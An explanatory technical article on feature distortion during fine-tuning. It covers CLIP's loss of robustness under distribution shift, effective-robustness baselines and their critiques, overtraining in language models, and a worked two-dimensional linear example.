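# Feature distortion during fine-tuning and methods that preserve pretrained robustness

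## Pretraining, fine-tuning and distribution shift

Pretraining is the training of a neural network on a large, general dataset. Fine-tuning then trains the network further on a new, usually smaller, dataset for a particular task. Many image classifiers and language systems are now built this way, because a pretrained network learns the task faster and usually becomes more accurate than one that starts from random weights. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) cites a typical gain, in which pretraining on unlabelled photographs raises the accuracy of ResNet-50, a common image network, from 94% to 98% on the ten-class benchmark CIFAR-10.

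That 98% is the accuracy on new CIFAR-10 images. Such a network gets 82% on STL, another collection of pictures of mostly the same kinds of object. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is later used on, and a model is robust to the extent that it stays accurate despite the shift. Pretraining also helps under distribution shift. On Living-17, a benchmark of animal photographs, a network trained from scratch reaches 58.2% on shifted test images, while one that is pretrained and then fine-tuned reaches 77.8%. But fine-tuning can also destroy some of the robustness gained from pretraining.

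### The feature extractor and the head

It helps to cut the network in two just below its last layer. In the notation of Kumar and colleagues,

f(x) = vᵀg_B(x).

The feature extractor g_B consists of every layer below the last one, with weights B. It maps an input x, such as an image, to a vector of k numbers called features. The head v is a list of k weights, and the output is the weighted sum of the features. With many classes, the head is a matrix with one column per class. Each column gives a score, and the model predicts the class with the highest score. All the nonlinear computation happens in g_B, so the head cannot use a property of the image that the features don't encode linearly.

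B₀ denotes the pretrained weights. Linear probing (LP) keeps B fixed at B₀ and trains only v. The features of each training image therefore stay fixed, so one can compute them once and fit an ordinary logistic regression to them. This takes little compute, and the optimization problem is convex, so training can't get stuck in an inferior local minimum. However, LP can't adapt the pretrained features to the new task.

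Full fine-tuning (FT) trains B and v together by gradient descent, with B starting at B₀. The pretrained network's last layer, if it has one, was trained for a different task, so v is usually a new head initialized with small random numbers. FT therefore starts with good features and a head that contains no information about the task. Because FT can adapt the features to the new labels, it is normally the more accurate method on data like the training set.

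CLIP, an image-and-text model that OpenAI released in 2021, can be used as a classifier without any training on the task. OpenAI trained its image encoder and text encoder on pairs of images and captions so that the two vectors for a matching pair are similar and those for a mismatched pair are not. To classify images, one writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a lemon", passes it through the text encoder and uses the resulting vector as that class's column in the head. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, therefore describes the text encoder as a network that generates the weights of a linear classifier. On this reading, each step of pretraining trains the model on a classification problem with 32,768 classes and one example of each.

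Used this way, CLIP is a zero-shot model. It still has the form vᵀg_B(x), and only the origin of v is different. Fine-tuning CLIP can then start from different heads. In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) started from the head built from class names, whereas Kumar and colleagues attached a random head for their FT runs. This difference matters a good deal in working out what causes the loss of robustness.

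### In-distribution and out-of-distribution data

Let P_id be the distribution that the fine-tuning examples come from, and P_ood a different distribution of inputs for the same task. For a loss function ℓ, which scores how wrong a prediction is, the in-distribution (ID) loss L_id(f) is the average of ℓ(f(x), y) over new pairs (x, y) from P_id. The out-of-distribution (OOD) loss L_ood(f) is the same average over P_ood. Both losses use examples outside the training set, so a model can have a large gap between ID and OOD accuracy without overfitting to the training examples.

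In-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) are defined relative to the fine-tuning set, not the pretraining data. CLIP's web data include sketches as well as photographs, so a sketch may be OOD for a model fine-tuned on photographs even though CLIP saw similar images in pretraining. Strictly speaking, the label "in-distribution" is wrong for a zero-shot model, which has not been trained on that distribution. Wortsman and colleagues therefore refer to a reference distribution and shifted distributions. The ID/OOD wording is more common and does no harm as long as ID always refers to the fine-tuning set.

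Most of the evidence on fine-tuning and robustness comes from a small stock of image benchmarks.

| Fine-tuning data (ID) | Test data (OOD) | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet: over a million images, 1,000 classes | ImageNet-V2 | A new collection that reproduces the original test set |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-R | Renditions such as paintings and sculptures, 200 classes |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | Sketches in place of photographs |
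| ImageNet | ImageNet-A | Natural images that a ResNet-50 gets wrong, 200 classes |
| ImageNet | ObjectNet | Objects in various scenes, 113 shared classes |
| CIFAR-10: small pictures, ten classes | CIFAR-10.1 | New pictures, almost the same collection method |
| CIFAR-10 | STL | Another image source, nine shared classes |
| Breeds Living-17: 17 animal categories | Other subtypes of each animal | For example, black and sloth bears in training, brown and polar bears in testing |
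| Breeds Entity-30: 30 categories such as "fruit" or "insect" | Other subtypes of each category | As in Living-17, with broader categories |
| DomainNet: sketches of everyday things | Photographs, clip art and paintings | The style of the picture |
| FMoW: satellite images, 62 kinds of land use | Later years, or other continents | Time and place |
| iWildCam: camera-trap photographs, 182 species | Cameras absent from training | The location |
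| Camelyon17: tissue patches, tumour or not | Other hospitals | How the hospital collects and processes samples |

The last three belong to WILDS, a benchmark of distribution shifts that arise in deployment. For instance, ecologists train a classifier on photographs from their existing camera traps and then run it on photographs from new traps. *WILDS* (2020) notes that traps differ in lighting, colour, camera angle, background, vegetation and how often each animal appears. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) describes the same structure in Camelyon17, with hospitals instead of camera traps.

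Papers use two versions of FMoW, so comparing their results requires care. The standard split, which *Contextual Vision Transformers for Robust Representation Learning* (2023) follows, has training images from 2002 to 2013 and test images from 2016 to 2018, and is scored by accuracy in the worst region. Kumar and colleagues instead train on images from North America and test on images from Africa and Europe.

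The shifts also differ greatly in size. ImageNet-V2 and CIFAR-10.1 come from attempts to repeat the original data collection, so a model that improves on the original test set should improve on them too. Improvement is less certain when the shift is to sketches or to data from a different continent.

### Spurious features and simplicity bias

Accuracy can fall under distribution shift because a model relies on a spurious feature, an input property that predicts the label in the training data but not elsewhere. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built a dataset that shows how this happens. Each image is a handwritten digit stacked on a small colour picture of a vehicle. One class always pairs a zero with a car, and the other always pairs a one with a truck. Either half of the image is enough, or nearly enough, to tell the classes apart.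 A network trained on the vehicles alone reaches 95.4% accuracy.

Four standard image networks trained on the stacked images all reached 100% accuracy. Randomizing the vehicle half of each test image left their outputs practically unchanged. When the digit half was randomized instead, the outputs no longer bore any relation to the class. The networks had learned to use only the digit. If zeros later appeared with trucks, the networks would label all of those images cars.

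Simplicity bias is the tendency of gradient training to use the easiest predictive feature first, sometimes to the exclusion of all others. On their synthetic data, Shah and colleagues measure how simple a feature is by the fewest straight pieces needed to build a decision boundary with the best accuracy the feature allows. A feature that needs one straight cut is therefore simpler than one that needs four. They proved that training a network with one hidden layer puts almost all the weight on the one-cut feature, even when a three-band feature predicts the label equally well. In another experiment, the networks used only the simple feature even though it was right 95% of the time and the complex features were always right. Applying these results to real photographs relies on the hypothesis that the spurious features in ordinary datasets tend to be the simple ones.

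Real data are less extreme. In Waterbirds, another standard test, most training images show waterbirds against water and landbirds against land. *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?* (2022) notes that networks trained on these images do badly on waterbirds over land. But *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) reports that when researchers replaced the background with plain grey, the same kind of network reached close to 94% accuracy even on its worst group of images. The network's features already included the bird, but the background had outweighed it.

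Pretraining changes which features are easy for a later task to learn. Classifying a bird by its shape requires a highly nonlinear boundary in the space of raw pixels, but a linear one may be enough in the space of pretrained features, which would make shape as simple to use as the background. This fits a 2020 finding by Hermann and Lampinen, reported in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023), that a trained model typically relied on whichever of two equally predictive image features was easier to decode linearly before training. Fine-tuning starts from B₀, so pretraining determines which feature is easier to decode at that point.

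In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) tested this on language models. They made 20 small datasets of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. In each, a target feature determined the label, such as whether the verb agreed with its subject, and a spurious feature, such as sentence length, tended to accompany it. They measured how extractable each feature was, meaning how quickly and accurately a classifier could learn to detect it from the pretrained model. Then they varied the share of training examples that had the spurious feature without the target feature, from none to half. The more extractable the target feature was relative to the spurious one, the fewer of these counterexamples the fine-tuned model needed before it used the target feature.

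*Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training Is Right for You* suggests, as a rule of thumb, that pretraining helps where a model would otherwise extrapolate poorly to a new domain, but not where the fine-tuning data are biased. This is compatible with the sentence experiments if a heavily biased dataset contains too few counterexamples for the model to learn to rely on even a feature that pretraining has prepared well.

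### What fine-tuning did to CLIP

In the best-known comparison, from 2021, Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP ViT-L/14@336px on ImageNet. The model is a large vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. Its ImageNet accuracy rose from 76.6% to 86.2%, but its average accuracy over five shifted test sets fell from 73.4% to 68.6%.

| Accuracy (%) | ImageNet | V2 | R | Sketch | ObjectNet | A | Average of the five shifts |
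|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6 | 70.5 | 89.0 | 60.9 | 69.1 | 77.7 | 73.4 |
| Only the head trained | 85.2 | 75.8 | 85.3 | 58.7 | 67.2 | 76.1 | 72.6 |
| All weights trained | 86.2 | 76.8 | 79.8 | 57.9 | 63.3 | 65.4 | 68.6 |

Strangely, training on more than a million additional labelled examples of ImageNet's classes made the model worse at recognizing those same classes in paintings, sketches and awkward photographs. Of the shifted sets, it improved only on ImageNet-V2, a near copy of ImageNet. The gain on ImageNet does not require this loss. WiSE-FT, which averages the weights of the zero-shot and fine-tuned models, beats both on ImageNet and on the average of the five shifted sets.

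In the middle row, training the head alone accounted for 8.6 of the 9.6 points gained on ImageNet and lowered accuracy under shift by 0.8 points. Training the feature extractor as well added one point on ImageNet but lowered accuracy under shift by another four. Most of the damage is therefore associated with changes to the features. A randomly initialized head cannot have caused it, because the run started from the head that CLIP's text encoder supplies, although that head may have matched ImageNet poorly enough to do some harm.

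When the zero-shot model performs poorly, fine-tuning can do little damage. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis et al., 2026) reports results for the smaller CLIP ViT-B/16 on iWildCam, scored by F1 averaged over species. Fine-tuning raises the score from 8.7 to 47.2 on the ID test set and from 11.0 to 35.6 at new cameras. Both scores also rise steeply on FMoW.

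On ImageNet, the same small model gains 13 points, from 68.3% to 81.3%, while its average over four shifts (excluding ObjectNet) barely changes, from 59.5% to 59.1%. That average includes a rise of almost ten points on ImageNet-V2 and losses of about six on both ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) reports similar results for the still coarser ViT-B/32, with ImageNet accuracy rising from 63.35% to 74.86% and average OOD accuracy falling from 57.44% to 56.59%. Models that do better on ImageNet usually also do better on its shifted versions, so a flat OOD average alongside a 13-point gain in ID accuracy is a substantial loss of effective robustness, which measures OOD accuracy relative to what ID accuracy predicts.

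## Measuring the robustness that fine-tuning loses

Fine-tuning changes both ID and OOD accuracy, so OOD accuracy alone doesn't show how much robustness a model has lost. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) give the example of one model that gets 80% on the standard test set and 75% on a shifted one, and another that gets 90% and 76%. By OOD accuracy, the second model is slightly more robust, but it loses 14 points under the shift, while the first loses 5. One would expect a model that is ten points better on the standard test set to be more than one point better on the shifted set.

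Effective robustness is the difference between a model's OOD accuracy and the OOD accuracy one would expect from its ID accuracy:

ρ(f) = Acc_ood(f) − β(Acc_id(f)).

Here β(a) is the expected OOD accuracy of an ordinary model with ID accuracy a, meaning one trained only on the ID data and without any robustness technique. The metric is only useful if ordinary models with the same ID accuracy also have similar OOD accuracy, which is true surprisingly often.

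### Accuracy on the line

To find β, one measures the ID and OOD accuracy of many ordinary models and converts each accuracy a to logit(a) = ln(a/(1 − a)). One then fits a straight line by least squares,

logit β(a) = w · logit(a) + b,

and converts its predictions back to accuracies. The logit scale stretches the two ends of the range, so that an improvement from 98% to 99% counts as much as one from 50% to 67%. Without it, a straight line would eventually predict accuracies above 100% or below zero. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, found that the logit scale raised the R² of the fit between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1 from 0.981 to 0.998. (R² is the share of the variation that the line accounts for.)

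Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models and fitted β to the 78 with standard training. R² was 1.00 after rounding for ImageNet-V2 and 0.95 for ObjectNet. Another 86 models used techniques meant to increase robustness, such as special data augmentation or training on adversarial examples, but most of these techniques gave no effective robustness to natural shifts. The main exceptions were models trained on much more data, and even their gains were small. On ImageNet-V2, effective robustness was +2.1 points for a network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes, +1.5 for several trained on a billion Instagram images, and −0.23 for another trained on 300 million images. People are about equally accurate on ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, so the models' lower accuracy on ImageNet-V2 isn't simply due to bad labels or impossible images.

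*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori et al., 2021) used more than 3,000 trained models to extend the finding to other datasets. On the probit scale, which is very similar to the logit, the linear fit had an R² of 0.995 for the shift from CIFAR-10 to STL and 0.984 for the standard split of FMoW, the satellite-image benchmark. Nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests fell on the same line as neural networks. Changing the model's size, the training time or the number of training examples moved models along the line but not off it. The usual ways of making a model more accurate therefore leave ρ near zero, which is why a large ρ is interesting.

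Miller and colleagues found that models pretrained on ImageNet stayed on the common line for CIFAR-10 and FMoW but followed a separate line for iWildCam, the camera-trap benchmark. On iWildCam, a pretrained model's ρ therefore depends on the group of models used to fit β.

### CLIP's scores before and after fine-tuning

Suppose the baseline for the CLIP results of the previous section were logit β(a) = logit(a) − 1. This line is invented to keep the arithmetic simple. The zero-shot model's ID accuracy of 76.6% has a logit of 1.19. Subtracting 1 leaves 0.19, which corresponds to an accuracy of 54.6%. The model gets 73.4% under shift, so ρ is +18.8 points.

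| Model | ID accuracy (%) | OOD accuracy (%) | Expected OOD accuracy, β (%) | ρ (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6 | 73.4 | 54.6 | +18.8 |
| Only the head trained | 85.2 | 72.6 | 67.9 | +4.7 |
| All weights trained | 86.2 | 68.6 | 69.7 | −1.1 |
| Average of zero-shot and fine-tuned weights | 86.8 | 76.9 | 70.8 | +6.1 |

The averaged model has the best accuracy on both kinds of data, but its ρ is only a third of the zero-shot model's. Choosing between the two by effective robustness would therefore favor the zero-shot model, even though it is less accurate on both. A model gets a high ρ by doing better under shift than its ID accuracy predicts, which is easier when ID accuracy is low. The maximum score without an accuracy gain under shift is also higher at lower accuracies. On this baseline, a model with no accuracy drop under shift would score 22 points at the zero-shot model's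 ID accuracy but only 16 at the averaged model's.

For this reason Taori and colleagues pair ρ with relative robustness, the change in OOD accuracy that an intervention causes. Full fine-tuning lowers CLIP's OOD accuracy by 4.8 points, whereas averaging leaves it 3.5 points above the zero-shot model's. The two measures can have opposite signs. Networks trained to resist adversarial examples had an average ρ of +6.7 points on a test of small changes between video frames, but their accuracy on the altered frames was 8.5 points lower than without that training. Taori and colleagues say a useful intervention should improve both.

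In the table, 14 of the 20 points of ρ disappear when only CLIP's head is trained, although that step did little harm to OOD accuracy, which fell mostly when the feature extractor changed. The table's baseline is invented, but a real one gives a similar result. Andreassen and colleagues fitted a line for ImageNet-V2, with w = 0.9225 and b = −0.4896. With CLIP's ImageNet-V2 accuracies, that line gives a ρ of +5.8 for the zero-shot model, +0.3 after training the head and −0.1 after training everything, even though accuracy on ImageNet-V2 rose at each step.

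Feature distortion can't explain a loss of robustness that occurs while the features are frozen. In that case, the model's ID accuracy has risen to the level expected of an ordinary model with the same OOD accuracy, but its accuracy on ImageNet-V2 hasn't fallen. Feature distortion might explain the fall in accuracy on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A after full fine-tuning. ρ falls in both cases, so one has to look at both ID and OOD accuracy to tell them apart.

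Fitting one line to the average of five test sets is also a simplification. In practice, researchers fit a separate β to each shift because the slopes differ. A single straight line doesn't fit ImageNet-A, because the dataset includes only images that a ResNet-50 got wrong. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than ResNet-50 score close to chance on it, while accuracy rises steeply among more accurate models, so they fitted two lines that meet at ResNet-50's accuracy.

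### Effective robustness in the course of fine-tuning

Andreassen and colleagues measured ρ after every epoch (one pass through the training data) of fine-tuning. Most of their models were BiT networks, image classifiers that Google had pretrained on collections ranging from ImageNet to JFT, an internal set of 300 million images. They fine-tuned these on ImageNet or CIFAR-10 and compared them with networks trained from random weights.

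The pretrained networks' ρ rose, peaked partway through training and then declined. During the decline, ID and OOD accuracy were both still rising, but OOD accuracy rose more slowly than the baseline predicted. Randomly initialized networks never had much effective robustness. By the end of training on ImageNet, the fine-tuned network had no effective robustness left on ImageNet-V2 but kept some on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. The claim that effective robustness "disappears at convergence" is therefore accurate for near copies of the training distribution but too strong for larger shifts.

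The peak was higher for larger networks and for larger and more varied pretraining sets. Changing the learning rate, changing the loss function, or training only the last layer instead of the whole network made little difference. The last-layer result agrees with the CLIP figures for ImageNet-V2, where training only the head removed nearly all of the effective robustness.

CLIP's text encoder isn't necessary for a high ρ either. Andreassen and colleagues built a zero-shot classifier from a BiT network by matching JFT's classes to ImageNet's. The classifier's ρ was about the same as zero-shot CLIP's, though its ImageNet accuracy was about five points lower.

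Models with high ρ also make different mistakes from ordinary ImageNet models. The ordinary models largely agree on which images are hard, and 4.8% of the test images were misclassified by every one of them. The best BiT network, stopped at its peak, got 10% of those images right, and zero-shot CLIP got about 8%. Andreassen and colleagues looked through the 237 of these images that the BiT network got right and saw no pattern in them.

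Helping a network remember its pretraining task during fine-tuning may not preserve its robustness. Researchers tested this on a small network, an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18, by mixing ImageNet images into its fine-tuning on CIFAR-10. Without the extra images, its ImageNet accuracy fell from 69% to 39% by the time it reached 92% on CIFAR-10. With them, its ImageNet accuracy was still 63%, but it kept no more effective robustness than it did without them.

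### How the loss depends on pretraining

Larger pretraining sets raise the peak of effective robustness, but models trained on them may also have more robustness to lose during fine-tuning. *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* (Hwang, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) introduces the ImageNet-RIB benchmark to study this. The benchmark uses eight variants of ImageNet, including ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and sets of cartoons and corrupted images. Researchers fine-tune a model on one variant, measure the change in its accuracy on the other seven, and repeat this for each variant. The score is the average change, so it measures relative robustness, not ρ.

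The first results came from ViT-B/16 networks that had already learned ImageNet's classes. The one pretrained on LAION-2B, a collection of two billion images with captions, started with the best average accuracy over the eight variants, 61.5%, but lost 38.1 points during fine-tuning. A network trained only on ImageNet started at 42.7% and gained 1.3 points, so it ended up far ahead. Unusual image styles in the fine-tuning data can't fully explain the loss, since the LAION-2B network still lost about 23 points on average over the eight variants when fine-tuned on ordinary ImageNet photographs. CLIP models also lost far more when fine-tuned on small subsets of ImageNet than on large ones.

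But most of the collapse came from the training settings. Hwang and colleagues had used stochastic gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.001, a standard choice for ImageNet classifiers. When they switched to AdamW, another optimizer, with a learning rate of 0.00001, as is usual for CLIP, the LAION-2B network's loss shrank from 38.1 points to 4.8. The network still fitted the fine-tuning data almost perfectly. The networks with web-scale pretraining continued to lose the most, so the ordering of the losses is more reliable than their size. With suitable settings, the larger pretraining set is still the better starting point, because a loss of 4.8 points leaves the LAION-2B network at about 57%, while the ImageNet-only network, which stayed within three points of its starting accuracy, can't have exceeded 46%.

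Updating the features does not always reduce robustness. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared seven fine-tuning methods over six training domains and reports that full fine-tuning had the highest OOD robustness, at 73%, and linear probing the lowest, at 61%. Robustness was also lower after fine-tuning on ordinary photographs, the domain closest to the pretraining data, than after fine-tuning on infographics or quick drawings. Frozen features may be a poor fit for domains so far from the pretraining data.

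Something similar happens in language models. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of pretraining length by training different checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, to follow instructions. Before this training, later checkpoints were always better. Afterwards, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens (pieces of words) was up to 3% worse at following instructions than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on a standard set of science questions. The paper uses "OOD" for tasks that the fine-tuning data don't cover, so the result is about forgetting other abilities rather than performance on the same task under a distribution shift.

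Springer and colleagues attribute the decline to progressive sensitivity, meaning that the same change to the weights does more damage the longer a model has been pretrained. They tested this by adding random noise of a fixed size to the weights of small models. The damage rose steadily with the number of pretraining tokens. Eventually it grew faster than the model without noise improved, so more pretraining made the model with noise worse.

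They also derived this in a two-layer linear network, which learns the singular values σ₁ > σ₂ > … of a d × d matrix one at a time, starting with the largest. Learning the n-th value reduces the squared error by σₙ². If noise of variance γ² is then added to every weight, the learned value also adds 2dγ²σₙ to the expected error. More pretraining is therefore harmful once σₙ falls below 2dγ². The small features learned late contribute little to accuracy but are just as exposed to noise. Penalizing movement away from the pretrained weights delays the point at which more pretraining becomes harmful, but somewhat reduces performance on the new task.

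It is unclear how general the effect is. Springer and colleagues did not see it in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model with up to 3 trillion tokens. The checkpoints also differed in learning rate as well as amount of data, because the learning rate falls during pretraining. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) examined SmolLM3-3B, a model whose developers kept the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and lowered it only at the end. Forgetting after fine-tuning jumped just when the rate began to fall, and so did sharpness, which is how steeply the loss rises when the weights move. They conclude that the falling learning rate, and not only the token count, causes overtraining, though they acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. The falling rate is probably not the whole explanation, since Springer and colleagues lowered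 it to zero in all their small models and still found that sensitivity grew with the number of tokens.

In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) approximate the rise in pretraining loss as ½‖Δ‖²κ, where Δ is the change in the weights during fine-tuning and κ is the curvature of the loss in the direction of Δ. Moving the weights less, or starting where the loss is flatter, can therefore limit forgetting. Rofin and colleagues' results fit the first option, since models fine-tuned with a lower learning rate forgot less even at the same fine-tuning loss. To test the second, Watts and colleagues continued pretraining OLMo-2-1B for 50 billion tokens with sharpness-aware minimization, which computes each update at a nearby point where the loss is higher and so favours flat regions. When fine-tuned on mathematics, this model forgot 31% less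 than one given the ordinary recipe. A pretrained model's accuracy therefore does not fully predict how well it will perform after fine-tuning.

### Objections to the baseline

The line β describes models trained on the ID data, but CLIP's pretraining used different data, which can change which models appear robust. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared models trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on YFCC, a set of captioned photographs, using ImageNet-V2 as the shifted test set. The YFCC models appeared more robust when ID accuracy was measured on ImageNet, but the ImageNet models did when it was measured on held-out YFCC images. In each case, the models that appeared more robust had been trained on the other dataset, so their ID accuracy was low for their general ability.

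Their solution is to predict OOD accuracy from both ID accuracies at once, which turns the line into a plane:

logit β(a₁, a₂) = w₁ · logit(a₁) + w₂ · logit(a₂) + b.

For ImageNet models and CLIP models trained on a 15-million-image subset of LAION, this raised the R² on ImageNet-R from 0.216 to 0.982. The LAION models' average effective robustness fell from about 6 points to zero. The loss from fine-tuning also largely disappeared. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, the LAION models' effective robustness averaged +2.0, while that of the YFCC models went from +0.8 to −0.3.

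This is a serious objection to the claim that CLIP has some special robustness beyond what its data provide, but a weaker one to using ρ to track one model through fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on ImageNet can reduce accuracy on the pretraining distribution, and a baseline that includes that accuracy will then predict a lower OOD accuracy as well. The score therefore leaves out part of the damage, even though the model has become worse at tasks such as recognizing lemons in sketches. The plane also requires a test set drawn from the pretraining data, which OpenAI has not released for CLIP. Shi and colleagues keep the single baseline for models trained on one dataset.

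Another difficulty is that ID and OOD accuracy sometimes don't fall along a line. On Camelyon17, the tumour-detection benchmark, Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% ID accuracy ranged from about 50% to 95% accuracy at a new hospital. Averaging over ten training runs did not remove the spread, so a ρ of +20 there would mean very little. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) reports several datasets on which models with higher ID performance did worse under shift. Teney, Oh and colleagues add that researchers who select models by ID performance, as is common, will miss the best OOD models and may never notice such a pattern.

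Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy training data, combined with many nuisance features that are irrelevant to the label, can be enough to make the correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy negative. They prove a lower bound on the OOD error of linear classifiers under such conditions. Spurious features can have the same effect when a model learns them instead of a more complex real signal.

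ρ is still valid where the linear fit is good, as it is for ImageNet-V2, but researchers should check the fit before using the metric. Shi and colleagues suggest requiring a minimum quality of fit. When there are no OOD labels to check against, *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) offers a substitute. It compares how often pairs of networks give the same answer on ID data and on OOD data. A linear relation between these rates indicates that the accuracies are on a line too. On a dataset like Camelyon17, it is better to report plain accuracies over many training runs.

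Finally, the "OOD" test sets may not be new to the pretrained model. Shi and colleagues point out that web-scale pretraining data may overlap with them in distribution, even though CLIP's developers considered direct overlap of images unlikely. If CLIP has seen many sketches, its accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch reflects broad training data more than an ability to generalize to new kinds of image. This matters less for measuring what fine-tuning loses, because the test set is still OOD relative to the fine-tuning data and an ability learned from sketches is still worth keeping. Exact duplicates would be a worse problem, because the zero-shot model could have memorized them. Its score would then be too high, and fine-tuning would appear to destroy robustness that never existed.

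## How training under a random head distorts the features

CLIP lost little accuracy under distribution shift when training changed only its head, and much more when training changed the feature extractor too. In 2022 Kumar and colleagues proposed a mechanism for this kind of loss, which they call feature distortion. Fine-tuning changes the features of inputs that resemble the training data, while the features of other inputs stay closer to what they were. Training fits the head to the changed features, so it does badly on the others. Kumar and colleagues trace the distortion to the head that fine-tuning starts from. A random head has to change a lot before it is useful, and the features change along with it.

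The proof covers only a very simple linear network, but the effect already appears there, and one can work out the result by hand for the smallest version.

### A linear network with good pretrained features

In the simple network, the feature extractor is a matrix:

f(x) = vᵀBx.

The input x has d entries, B is a k × d matrix and the head v has k entries. The output is linear in x, but the training problem is not convex because v and B are multiplied together. The correct label, without noise, is y = v⋆ᵀB⋆x, where B⋆ and v⋆ are the ideal features and head. With w⋆ = B⋆ᵀv⋆, this becomes y = w⋆ᵀx.

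Pretraining has produced features B₀ close to B⋆. The rows of both matrices have length one and are at right angles to each other. Rotating the features and the head together leaves every prediction unchanged, so the feature error is the smallest distance over all rotations U:

ε = min_U ‖B₀ − UB⋆‖₂.

A small ε means the pretrained features are good for both ID and OOD inputs. One way to get such features is to pretrain on data that covers both, as a large web collection of photographs and sketches might.

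Let S be the span of the fine-tuning inputs, meaning the set of all their weighted sums, and let m be its dimension, which is smaller than d. Kumar and colleagues give the example d = 10,000, m = 5,000 and k = 100. OOD inputs also have components outside S. Many combinations of v and B fit the training set perfectly but disagree outside S, and the starting point determines which of them training reaches. A proof therefore has to follow the whole path of training, which has no known closed form. To make this easier, Kumar and colleagues study gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

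### Why features change only inside the training span

Let rᵢ = vᵀBxᵢ − yᵢ be the error on training input xᵢ, and let q = Σᵢ rᵢxᵢ be the sum of the training inputs weighted by their errors. The squared loss Σᵢ rᵢ² has the gradients

∇_B = 2vqᵀ and ∇_v = 2Bq.

The vector q is a weighted sum of training inputs, so it lies in S. If a direction u is orthogonal to S, then qᵀu = 0 and therefore ∇_B u = 0. The features of u, given by Bu, thus stay at B₀u throughout training. Features generally change in directions inside S.

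Any input x is the sum of a part s in S and a part u orthogonal to S. After fine-tuning, its features are Bs + B₀u, which combines new features for s with old features for u. If training had multiplied all the features by the same factor, rescaling the head could compensate, but the head cannot compensate for a change in only some directions.

### A worked example in two dimensions

Let d = 2 and k = 1, so that B is a single row (b₁, b₂) and v is one number. The true weights are w⋆ = (1, 1), and the pretrained features B₀ = (1, 1)/√2 ≈ (0.71, 0.71) point in the same direction. The only training input is (1, 0), with label 1. S is therefore the horizontal axis, and the training data contains no information about the vertical direction.

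Linear probing keeps B₀ fixed and requires v/√2 = 1, so v = √2. The product vB is then (1, 1), and the model is correct on every input, including the unseen input (0, 1).

Full fine-tuning starts here from v = 0. The entry b₂ can't change, and the other two weights follow

dv/dt = 2(1 − vb₁)b₁ and db₁/dt = 2(1 − vb₁)v.

Multiplying the first equation by v and the second by b₁ makes their right-hand sides equal, so v² and b₁² grow at the same rate. Their difference v² − b₁² therefore keeps its starting value of −1/2. Training ends when vb₁ = 1. Substituting v = 1/b₁ into v² − b₁² = −1/2 gives b₁⁴ − b₁²/2 − 1 = 0, so b₁ ≈ 1.13 and v ≈ 0.88. The prediction for (1, 0) is now correct, but the prediction for (0, 1) is 0.88 × 0.71 ≈ 0.62 instead of 1.

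Because b₁ grew during training, a head of 0.88 was enough to fit the training input. The unseen direction still has its old feature of 0.71 and would need a head of 1.41. The features now point 32 degrees above the horizontal axis instead of 45.

The same calculation works for other starting heads.

| Starting head | Final v | Final b₁ | Prediction for (1, 0) | Prediction for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
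| 0 | 0.88 | 1.13 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 1.13 | 0.88 | 1 | 0.80 |
| √2, from probing | 1.41 | 0.71 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.94 | 0.52 | 1 | 1.37 |
| −√2 | −1.41 | −0.71 | 1 | −1 |

All five runs fit the training input perfectly, but only the run that starts from the probed head predicts correctly on the unseen input. The parameters in that run never change because the training error is zero from the start. A head that is too large makes b₁ shrink, and the model's prediction for the unseen input is then too large. A head with the wrong sign flips the sign of b₁, and the prediction for the unseen input also has the wrong sign.

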